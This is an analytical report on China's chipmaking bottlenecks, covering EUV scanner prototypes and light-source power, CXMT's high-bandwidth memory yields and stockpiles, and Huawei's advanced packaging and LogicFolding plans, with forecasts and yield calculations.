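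The prototype is weaker evidence that China can manufacture EUV scanners because it contains salvaged parts. The team could build one machine from salvaged parts, but would need a steady supply of identical parts to build 20.

Reports since then don't show that the prototype has made a working chip. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that it hadn't exposed a wafer, a stronger claim than Reuters' statement that it had made no working chips. Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists on 29 September that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). The project is secret, so engineers could have exposed test wafers without outsiders knowing. Still, Yu would have had little reason to play down a machine that was close to production.

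In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware found no primary source that confirmed this.

### How bright are China's light sources?

At least three Chinese groups have reported results for EUV light sources. The physicist Lin Nan, who worked at ASML until 2021, leads one of them. Asia Times reported that his team hit tin with a solid-state laser and reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, slightly above the 3.2% a Dutch research centre achieved in a comparable experiment in 2019. The team thinks 6% is possible in theory. Reuters lists Lin among the experts China recruited from abroad, but Asia Times found no public evidence linking him to the Shenzhen laboratory.

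Lin's 3.42% efficiency is less of a problem than his laser's power. With ASML's 20-kilowatt laser and the same losses, that efficiency would give about 130 watts of light instead of 210, and 130 watts is enough for a useful scanner. But Lin's laser fired pulses of at most 600 millijoules in a laboratory experiment. To fire such pulses 50,000 times a second, it would need an average power of 30 kilowatts and would have to sustain it for months.

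Zhao Yongpeng's group at Harbin Institute of Technology combines a laser with an electric discharge that heats the tin further. Their light source has reportedly reached about 100 watts. Analysts cited by Asia Times think this kind of source is hard to scale up, and companies usually use it for jobs such as inspecting masks.

The newest light source comes from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup that showed a prototype at an industry fair in autumn 2026. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), but EconoTimes couldn't confirm that these specifications were for the model on display. Langdao says 90% of the components are Chinese. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports that the conversion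 efficiency is above 2% and that the company is already developing a more powerful successor.

ASML's figures allow a rough estimate of what such sources could do. A scanner needs some time to move each wafer, and exposure time that falls as the source gets brighter. ASML's 85 wafers an hour at 125 watts and 125 an hour at 250 watts fit the formula

$$\text{seconds per wafer} \approx 15 + \frac{3{,}400}{P_{EUV}}$$

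At 350 watts it gives 146 wafers an hour, close to the 145 ASML had planned. The table shows its results for the two Chinese light sources whose power has been published, assuming all their light enters a scanner as good as ASML's was around 2018.

| Source | Conversion efficiency | EUV power | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Nan's group | 3.42% | – | – |
| Harbin | – | about 100 W | about 73 |
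| Langdao Silex | over 2% | over 15 W | about 15 |
| ASML, 2018 | about 5.5% | 250 W | 125 |
| ASML, 2026 | – | up to 600 W | about 220 |

Langdao's light source probably delivers less than 15 watts to the scanner. A 1,000-watt laser with an efficiency of 2% produces 20 watts of EUV light, so delivering 15 would mean losing only 25%, while ASML lost almost 80%. Langdao more likely measured the light close to the plasma. With ASML's losses, about 3 watts would reach the scanner, enough for three wafers an hour, which would put Langdao between ASML's machines of 2006 and 2010. The same doubt applies to Harbin's 100 watts, because the reports don't say where the group measured it.

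Another Chinese idea is to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator. Tsinghua University's design needs a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project, according to Tom's Hardware.

ASML is also improving its machines. TrendForce (2026) reported that ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source and expects customers to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade. A Chinese scanner doesn't have to match this to be useful in China, but fabs that use ASML's machines will have a growing cost advantage.

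### Why the forecasts differ

The published forecasts range from 2028 to more than a decade from now, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Who made it | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Chinese government, via Reuters | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | An official target |
| 2030 | People close to the project, via Reuters | The same | The prototype is still crude, especially its optics |
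| 2029–2031 | Langdao's exhibition staff | Volume production of its light source | Power and long-term stability must improve |
| After 2036 | Korean experts | A commercially viable scanner | Current performance is far too low |
| No date | François-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS | – | China's lithography is where ASML was in 2004 |

The people close to the Shenzhen project, who know the machine best, give 2030 as the date for working chips. They may not know how long the later steps will take, because nobody in China has yet taken an EUV scanner into production. ASML had its first full-size test chips in 2008, ten years before customers found its machines productive enough.

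Langdao's estimate of three to five years covers only the light source. A buyer would still need mirrors, stages and the rest of a scanner, though other groups could develop these at the same time. The estimate also comes from staff who were promoting the product. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems, and these delayed ASML for years.

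The Korean experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) are more sceptical and doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University pointed out that China announced a DUV scanner several years ago and that he had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Both are good reasons to discount announcements, but they have little bearing on the secret work in Shenzhen, which Reuters learned about from people who weren't supposed to talk.

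The Tom's Hardware article *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* doesn't support a forecast that China's first EUV product will arrive in 2041. That date assumes China will match the pace of ASML, which took 15 years to get from 2004 to its first EUV product. Although the headline is about EUV, the article is about Chinese lithography in general and predicts a change in two to five years, when Chinese companies mass-produce immersion DUV scanners.

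### From a first wafer to a useful fleet

Exposing one wafer would show that the prototype's light source, optics and stages work together. Good chips from that wafer would show that the patterns are sharp and line up. A chipmaker would also want to know how many good wafers the machine makes in a month, how often it stops and how long its parts last.

The table uses ASML's dates to make a rough estimate. It starts from the 2028 and 2030 dates for first chips and adds either the time ASML needed or half of it. The faster case uses half because China would be copying a known technology, but that fraction is only an assumption.

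| Milestone | ASML | China at ASML's pace | China in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chips | 2008 | 2028–2030 | 2028–2030 |
| Machine good enough for production | 2018 | 2038–2040 | 2033–2035 |
| More than 100 machines in use | 2021 | 2041–2043 | 2035–2037 |

China could build production EUV machines before 2033 if its engineers are further along than the reports suggest, or if SMIC accepts a much worse machine than TSMC did. SMIC is quite likely to accept one, since its alternative is more multipatterning. Fomenkov's slides show one EUV exposure replacing three immersion exposures for a layer of fine wires. SMIC could also use its first EUV scanners only for the few layers where multipatterning does the most harm, as TSMC did on its first EUV process, which used EUV for only about four layers.

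This would greatly reduce the number of machines it needed. Suppose SMIC wants to make 50,000 wafers a month and each scanner exposes wafers half of the time. A Chinese scanner that processed 30 wafers an hour would need about 32 watts at its entrance, by the formula above. It would make 10,800 exposures a month.

| EUV exposures per wafer | Scanners needed at 125 wafers an hour | Scanners needed at 30 wafers an hour |
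|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 19 |
| 15 | 17 | 70 |

At ten machines a year, a manufacturer would take about two years to build 19 slow scanners and seven years to build 70. That rate may be optimistic at first. In 2016, six years after ASML shipped its first pre-production machine, customers were running only eight of the newer NXE:3300B. By 2022 ASML was trying to raise output from 40 machines a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that its suppliers' capacity was the main obstacle. China's suppliers would also have to learn to make each part in volume, and several don't yet make a part good enough for one production machine.

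## How long will high-bandwidth memory limit Chinese AI chips?

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably limit China's output of its best AI chips until about 2029, or longer if CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, falls behind current forecasts. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is nearly gone.

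Beijing seems to see the problem the same way. Patel and Kourabi report that during trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

### Why AI chips need such fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and the KV cache, which stores results for all earlier tokens. Suppose the weights and cache take up 80 gigabytes. Memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second, as in Huawei's Ascend 950DT, can supply them 50 times a second. At 1.6 terabytes a second, it could supply them only 20 times, and a faster processor would spend more time waiting for data. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), most language models run into this limit when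 they write answers.

HBM is fast because many wires connect it to the processor. One stack of HBM3E, the type that now accounts for most HBM revenue, has more than 1,000. A circuit board can't hold wires packed that densely, so the stack has to sit right beside the processor on an interposer. Usually only two edges of the processor are free for memory, so manufacturers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

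### How manufacturers make a stack

1. A fab makes DRAM dies on a wafer, much as it does for ordinary memory. HBM dies need space for vertical connections, so they hold less data for their size. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4.
2. Etching tools cut deep holes into the silicon, and other tools line them and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry data and power up the stack. The top die doesn't need them.
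3. The manufacturer fixes the wafer to a carrier and grinds down the back until the copper shows. A 12-high stack, with its base, traditionally has to fit into 720 micrometres, or about 55 for each layer and the gap above it.
4. Further tools add tiny solder bumps to both faces. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and throws away those that fail.
5. Bonding machines stack eight or 12 dies on a base die, a logic chip that connects them to the processor. SK Hynix forms all the joints in one heating step, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn.
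6. The manufacturer tests the finished stack. A weak one can still fail later, and Patel, Xie and Bennett say HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

An ordinary DRAM line can already do much of the work of making HBM. To convert it, the manufacturer mainly has to add equipment for the TSVs and bumps, which takes much less time than building a new fab.

### How losses build up

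Every layer has to bond properly. If each does so with probability p, the share of n-high stacks that survive is

$$\text{stacking yield} = p^n$$

At a 98% yield per layer, about 85% of 8-high stacks and 78% of 12-high stacks work. The table also shows a 95.6% yield per layer, which would give the 70% stacking yield that *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes for CXMT's 8-high HBM3.

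| Success per layer | 8-high | 12-high | 16-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95.6% | 70% | 58% | 49% |

Tall stacks do somewhat worse than this in practice, because a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer can add up over 12.

CXMT probably loses even more dies earlier, when it tests them individually. Wang and colleagues assume that only 35% pass, although makers of ordinary DRAM eventually reach 85% to 90% on a comparable process. HBM dies are larger, and power has to reach the top of the stack without the voltage dropping too far. SK Hynix limited the voltage drop in HBM3E by using almost six times as many TSVs for power.

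The whole path from wafers to stacks is

$$\text{stacks} = \frac{\text{wafers} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield}}{\text{dies per stack}} \times \text{stacking yield}$$

At SK Hynix's HBM3 density, a 16-gigabit die covers 100 square millimetres, and about 640 fit on a wafer after losses at the edge. Eight of them make a 16-gigabyte stack. With the yields that Wang and colleagues assume, one wafer gives

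$$\frac{640 \times 0.35}{8} \times 0.70 \approx 19.6$$

stacks. This may be a little generous, since CXMT's dies could be less dense than SK Hynix's. If CXMT raised its die yield to 70% and its stacking yield to 85%, it would get almost 48 stacks from the same wafer. Better yields could therefore more than double its output without a single new machine.

The formula also gives a rough figure for 2026. Turning a memory wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind Wang and colleagues' report, estimates CXMT's HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. If starts rose steadily, CXMT started about 110,000 wafers in those 12 months, enough for 2.2 million stacks. Patel and Kourabi had forecast about 2 million. The 2.2 million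 figure is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei can build about 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026, after subtracting other buyers' share and packaging losses.

These three figures all depend on SemiAnalysis's view of CXMT, so they aren't independent. News since the summer suggests they are too high.

### Where CXMT, XMC and YMTC stand

CXMT planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but put it off to the second half. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had only enough supplies for samples, and that an industry source told ZDNet Korea mass production was unlikely that year. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for HBM3E, since customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

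CXMT seems to have moved on to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* added that mass production could follow in 2027.

The most detailed account is Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published on 28 October and based on two anonymous sources. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it will probably cost more than foreign memory. CXMT has also sent customers a second version meant to improve the yield.

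A yield of 20% to 30% is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3, which is easier to make. That is mildly encouraging for CXMT, though it's unclear whether the samples were 8-high or 12-high.

XMC is much further behind. Patel, Xie and Bennett describe it as part of Huawei's own HBM effort, in which SJSemi packages XMC's wafers. In August 2025 both companies were still working at research scale, and both are on the US Entity List. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. YMTC's clearest connection to HBM is through XMC, its affiliate.

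Huawei now ships accelerators with its own brand of HBM, but Downing notes that the company hasn't said who supplies it. The dies could come from CXMT, XMC or abroad. Until someone takes one of these stacks apart, estimates of how many Ascend chips use Chinese memory will be hard to check.

| Generation | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron in 2026 | Chinese makers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | An older product | Delayed at CXMT, which may skip it |
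| HBM3E | Most of the industry's HBM revenue | Small quantities at CXMT |
| HBM4 | On sale, for chips such as Nvidia's Rubin | No reported production |
| HBM4E | Samsung has shipped samples | No reported production |

CXMT is at least one generation behind in what it can sell, and closer to two in performance. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that is faster than the industry standard, which may recover some of the lost speed. On paper, each of the four stacks in Huawei's 950DT delivers about 1 terabyte a second, the same as each of the eight stacks in Nvidia's Blackwell.

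### The stockpile and the smugglers

Most of China's 13 million stockpiled stacks came from Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers. Patel and Kourabi estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in December 2024, between the announcement of the US rule and the deadline for full compliance. They expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks it will last until some time in 2026.

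Epoch AI's calculation assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of its packages worked:

| | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share: 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB | 166 |
| Used in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (64 GB each) | −24 |
| Used in about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (128 GB each) | −98 |
| Left for 2026 | 45 |

The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. Huawei can use the old stacks only in old chips, because most are HBM2E, which is too slow and holds too little data for the 950DT.

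After that, foreign HBM has to come in illegally or through gaps in the rules. The US controls cover loose stacks, but a supplier can still export a finished chip with HBM on it if the chip's computing power is low enough. Patel, Xie and Bennett described a trade in these chips, in which Chinese buyers removed the memory to reuse it. Patel and Kourabi believed this route had closed by September 2025. But in June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through foreign offices and partners in third countries.

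How much smuggled HBM reaches China is very uncertain. To estimate that 80,000 950DTs would have newly smuggled HBM in 2026, Epoch AI assumed that two distributors of Samsung's chips charged $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory in those chips would cost about $115 million. Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. If the distributors charged three times what Epoch AI assumed, the same revenue would pay for the memory in only about 27,000 chips.

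Smuggling may also get harder because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can't keep up with demand from their legal customers and so have little reason to risk breaking the rules.

The shortage is already visible in prices. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

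### The Ascend 950PR's substitute memory

The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of HBM at 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C.

Huawei hasn't said what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. A picture said to show the chip supports this, because the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT could also have designed custom memory for Huawei.

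The 950PR handles "prefill", the stage in which the model reads the user's prompt. The processor can work on many of the prompt's tokens at once, so it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. "Decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer, produces only one token at a time for each user.

The 950PR can perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so it can do 1,250 operations for each byte it reads. Each token needs about two operations per weight, and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so each token needs about four operations per byte. By this rough calculation, the chip has to process about 310 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its processor busy.

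A prompt of a few thousand tokens easily provides that many. During decode, the chip would have to write answers for about 310 users at once and read a separate KV cache for each. The 950DT, with its faster memory, needs only about 125 tokens at a time.

This makes the 950PR useful for work with long inputs and short outputs, such as searching through documents. It is a poor fit for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Patel and Kourabi also consider slower memory unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of trial answers during training.

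An AI company can use both versions together, with 950PRs reading the prompts and 950DTs writing the answers. This reduces the need for HBM but doesn't eliminate it. Scarce HBM isn't the only reason to split the work this way. Epoch AI suspects that American labs may also read prompts with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has nearly the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. But Huawei's published plans up to 2029 don't include using slower memory more widely.

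### Could the shortage end by 2028?

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use many more of its wafers for HBM. The table shows their year-end forecasts and how many 16-gigabyte stacks CXMT would make in a year at each rate if its yields stayed at 35% and 70%.

| End of year | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share | Stacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 1.2 million |
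| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 7.1 million |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 12.9 million |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 23.5 million |

At the rate forecast for the end of 2027, CXMT would produce as much HBM each year as the entire foreign stockpile, even with today's poor yields. With better yields of 70% and 85%, the 2028 rate would give about 57 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's weak processors will be a growing part of its problem.

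CXMT has several advantages. It can convert existing lines, and it bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected tighter controls. In September 2025 it could still get advanced equipment for making TSVs from Japanese suppliers. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that CXMT began mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September. The article also says Huawei has brought forward its next HBM-class chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Huawei would have little reason to do that if it expected to have no memory for the chip, though it could launch with very few to sell.

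Whether this would end the shortage depends on how many logic dies need memory. SMIC gets about 31 pairs of working Ascend 950 dies from each logic wafer if its defect density is what Epoch AI assumes. Each pair makes one chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, so the 31 pairs need 186 of the 16-gigabyte stacks. CXMT would need about 9.5 memory wafers to supply them at its present yields, or about four at the better yields. So 100,000 HBM wafers a month could supply memory for 10,500 to 26,000 logic wafers.

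That is far more than the roughly 5,000 logic wafers a month that Huawei needs for 1.5 million Ascend chips a year. If SMIC's output grows slowly, logic could become the scarcer input. But if China gets anywhere near its reported target of 100,000 advanced logic wafers a month and uses a large part of them for AI chips, memory will stay in short supply. Later chips will also need more memory. The full 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT already uses 50% more, and Epoch AI assumes 384 gigabytes for the Ascend 980, due in 2029.

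### Why it may last longer

CXMT currently has a strong financial reason not to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, far more of its dies work, and a worldwide shortage has pushed prices up. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, with almost all of its sales coming from ordinary memory. Its share prospectus sets out how it will spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) and doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues think the DRAM shortage could last through 2028, so CXMT may have this incentive until then.

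Their forecast of 100,000 wafers assumes that the government will push CXMT into HBM anyway. It probably can, because state investors own more than 30% of the company. But improving yields is harder for officials than assigning wafers. CXMT has to learn to build 12-high stacks, and even SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are struggling with cracked dies and heat in 12-high HBM4. The MATCH Act, if Congress passes it, could also cut CXMT off from immersion scanners and their maintenance.

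SemiAnalysis's earlier predictions about CXMT's HBM capacity were too optimistic. In August 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett expected CXMT's TSV capacity to match Micron's by the end of that year. A month later, Patel and Kourabi wrote that CXMT hadn't yet built up the tools to convert its lines, and Wang and colleagues now think it was using only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of the year. SemiAnalysis did better at predicting CXMT's technology, since Patel and Kourabi thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026.

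Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. As those companies make more chips, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Other memory makers, including Fujian Jinhua, could add to the supply by 2030, but they have even more to learn than CXMT.

The forecast points to 2029 more than 2028. If CXMT starts 100,000 HBM wafers in December 2028, Huawei will get finished accelerators from them in about May 2029. A one-year delay would move that to May 2030, and would not be unusual given the delays to HBM3. The best early sign will be CXMT's yield in 2027. If it is still near 25% at the end of the year, CXMT will need more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of stacks as it would with the better yields, and it will have to divert them from much more profitable memory.

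## Is advanced packaging a chokepoint or a way round one?

Advanced packaging helps China get round other shortages more than it holds China back. Chinese firms can still buy most of the machines it requires, and they have long assembled chips. But larger packages need more silicon, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack one logic die on another in an AI chip until 2030.

### Joining logic and memory on an interposer

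TSMC's name for its process, CoWoS, stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is roughly the order of the work:

1. A fab makes the interposers on a silicon wafer. It prints dense copper wiring on them and fills deep holes with copper, so that signals can reach the underside.
2. The packager tests the logic dies and memory stacks and discards the bad ones.
3. A machine places each good part on an interposer, with its solder bumps touching the pads, and heat melts the solder.
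4. Resin fills the gaps around the bumps and encloses the dies, which protects the joints when the chip warms and cools.
5. A grinder thins the back of the wafer until the copper shows. Other tools add larger bumps there, and a saw separates the units.
6. The packager solders each unit to a substrate, a small circuit board, and tests the complete accelerator.

The resin has set by the final test, so the packager can't replace a bad memory stack, and a single cracked joint can waste every die in the package.

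The risk grows with the number of parts because the packager has to attach every one successfully, as with the layers of a memory stack.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has ten main parts: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for it, which implies a success rate of about 97.8% per part. The table shows the yields that the same success rate would give for other packages, and the yields that higher rates would give.

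| Parts in the package | 97.8% per part | 99% per part | 99.8% per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 87% | 94% | 99% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 15 | 72% | 86% | 97% |
| 30 | 51% | 74% | 94% |

This simple model leaves out warping, which gets worse as packages grow because silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated.

Better packaging would also stretch China's scarce memory. If Huawei raised its packaging yield from 80% to 98%, it would get over a fifth more accelerators from the same memory stacks.

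### How far behind are Chinese packagers?

TSMC measures its interposers in multiples of the largest area a scanner can print at once, about 850 square millimetres. It is producing packages 5.5 times that area and plans to make one 14 times that area in 2028 (TSMC, 2026). TrendForce reported in August that yields on the 5.5-times size were consistently above 98%, and as high as 99% for some products.

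Huawei's chips are the best public evidence of what Chinese packagers can do. The sizes below are estimates that count only the area of the logic and memory, at about 110 square millimetres per memory stack, so the real interposers are somewhat larger.

| Package | Year | Size, in multiples of 850 mm² | Main contents | Packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 2.6 | 2 logic dies, 8 HBM stacks | 80% (assumed) |
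| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | about 1.5 | 2 smaller logic dies, 4 HBM stacks | – |
| TSMC, in production | 2026 | 5.5 | Varies by customer | 98–99% |
| TSMC, planned | 2027 | 9.5 | – | – |
| TSMC, planned | 2028 | 14 | About 10 logic dies, 20 HBM stacks | – |

Individual Chinese firms' capabilities are harder to establish. JCET announced in January 2023 that it was shipping multi-die packages with a total package area of up to about 1,500 square millimetres, so the silicon inside covered less than 1.8 times the printable area. Tongfu has packaged processors for AMD for years. SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi), which began as a joint venture of SMIC and JCET, works most directly on joining logic to HBM. None of this shows how many large AI packages each firm can make in a month, or how many of those packages work.

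Huawei's volumes are much smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but about half of them use slower memory that doesn't have to sit beside the processor. That leaves roughly 750,000 packages with HBM, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips. TSMC's lead in capacity will probably grow, since Focus Taiwan reports that the company expects its advanced packaging capacity to increase by more than 80% a year through 2027.

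Epoch AI treats memory, not packaging, as the limit on Huawei's output through 2028, but says its estimates would be upper bounds if packaging ran short first.

Huawei is relying on packaging for most of its next gains. It plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, so the Ascend 970 of 2028 should be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. If all the rest of the gain came from more silicon, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much logic area as the 950, or nearly seven dies of 400 square millimetres. Seven dies and eight memory stacks would make a package of 15 parts, covering a little over four times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

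Better circuit designs and faster clocks could reduce that. Still, Chinese packagers would have to make packages approaching TSMC's 2026 size by the end of 2028. To keep the yield at 80% with 15 parts per package, they would need to raise the success rate per part from 97.8% to 98.5%. This looks achievable, but TSMC plans to put 30 parts in a package that same year.

### Which packaging tools can China buy?

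Epoch AI lists the tools needed to stack dies, roughly in the order a manufacturer uses them. Ordinary interposer packaging needs many of the same tools. TSVs are copper-filled holes through the silicon.

| Step | Main suppliers | Under export control? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Partly: Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's aren't |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
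| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The US rules of December 2024 fit this pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary lists etching, deposition and inspection equipment among the restricted types, but not equipment for bonding, grinding or sawing. The rules cover only specified kinds of inspection tools, so some are restricted and others are not.

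A "no" in the table refers only to the machine, but the rules also depend on the buyer. Huawei, SMIC and SJSemi are all on the Entity List, so an American supplier such as KLA needs a licence to sell them many tools that other buyers in China can get without one. American law covers fewer of the machines made by EV Group in Austria or Besi in the Netherlands.

Sources disagree about whether export controls cover machines like Besi's, which bond single dies to a wafer. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, as saying that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control this equipment, and that this is one reason Huawei chose to bond whole wafers. Epoch AI's table lists the machines as uncontrolled, and Besi's accounts give that some support. Chinese customers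 accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, though the company also sells simpler machines.

Wafer bonders are close to being a chokepoint, though nobody has used them as one. EV Group is the only key supplier Epoch AI lists, and an Austrian or EU export control could cut China off from it. But China is preparing substitutes. Naura showed a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Yang says Naura and another Chinese toolmaker, Piotech, can already supply tools precise enough for Huawei's current process.

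### How LogicFolding works

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for dividing a circuit between two stacked layers of transistors. It is part of a wider strategy called "tau scaling", after the Greek letter engineers use for a delay. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, argues that designers should try to shorten the time signals take at every level, from the transistor to the data centre. Ways to do this include making transistors smaller and wires shorter.

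Huawei joins the layers by hybrid bonding. Machines polish two finished wafers very flat, align them face to face and press them together. The insulating surfaces stick to each other, and as the wafers heat up, the copper pads on each side expand and fuse.

The pads can't be much further apart than the wires they connect, or each signal has to travel sideways to reach one, which adds back some of the wire that folding was meant to remove. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), He Tingbo gives the spacing in the first folded phone chip as 1.5 micrometres, compared with about 10 in some of the most advanced stacked logic chips on sale. That allows about 44 times as many connections in the same area. Huawei says it has made test chips with a spacing of 1 micrometre and expects to reach 0.72, the spacing of the top layer of wires, within three years.

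Huawei unveiled the chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei says the chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. On typical processor cores, the wires on folded paths are 20% shorter.

That gain depends on Huawei counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Techsoda reports that SemiAnalysis calculated that the same method would give AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with stacked dies, about 460 million transistors per square millimetre.

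Bonding whole wafers also makes both layers the same size, so each square millimetre of the chip uses two square millimetres of silicon. The folded chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area but only 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, compared with 155 million for its predecessor. Huawei needs about 30% more silicon than before for the same number of transistors, at a time when SMIC's advanced wafers are scarce. It may save some of those wafers by making the second layer on SMIC's older N+2 process, as an outside teardown suggests.

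### When will it reach AI chips?

He Tingbo's May paper says the Ascend 990 will be the first AI chip with LogicFolding, "around 2030". Until then, Ascend chips will use interposers and more conventional stacking, while Huawei improves LogicFolding on its phone chips.

She also said in May that Huawei would make "1.4-nanometer" chips by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). That figure refers to equivalent density, and the transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm class. Epoch AI expects the chip to use more power and cost more than one made on a real 1.4 nm process.

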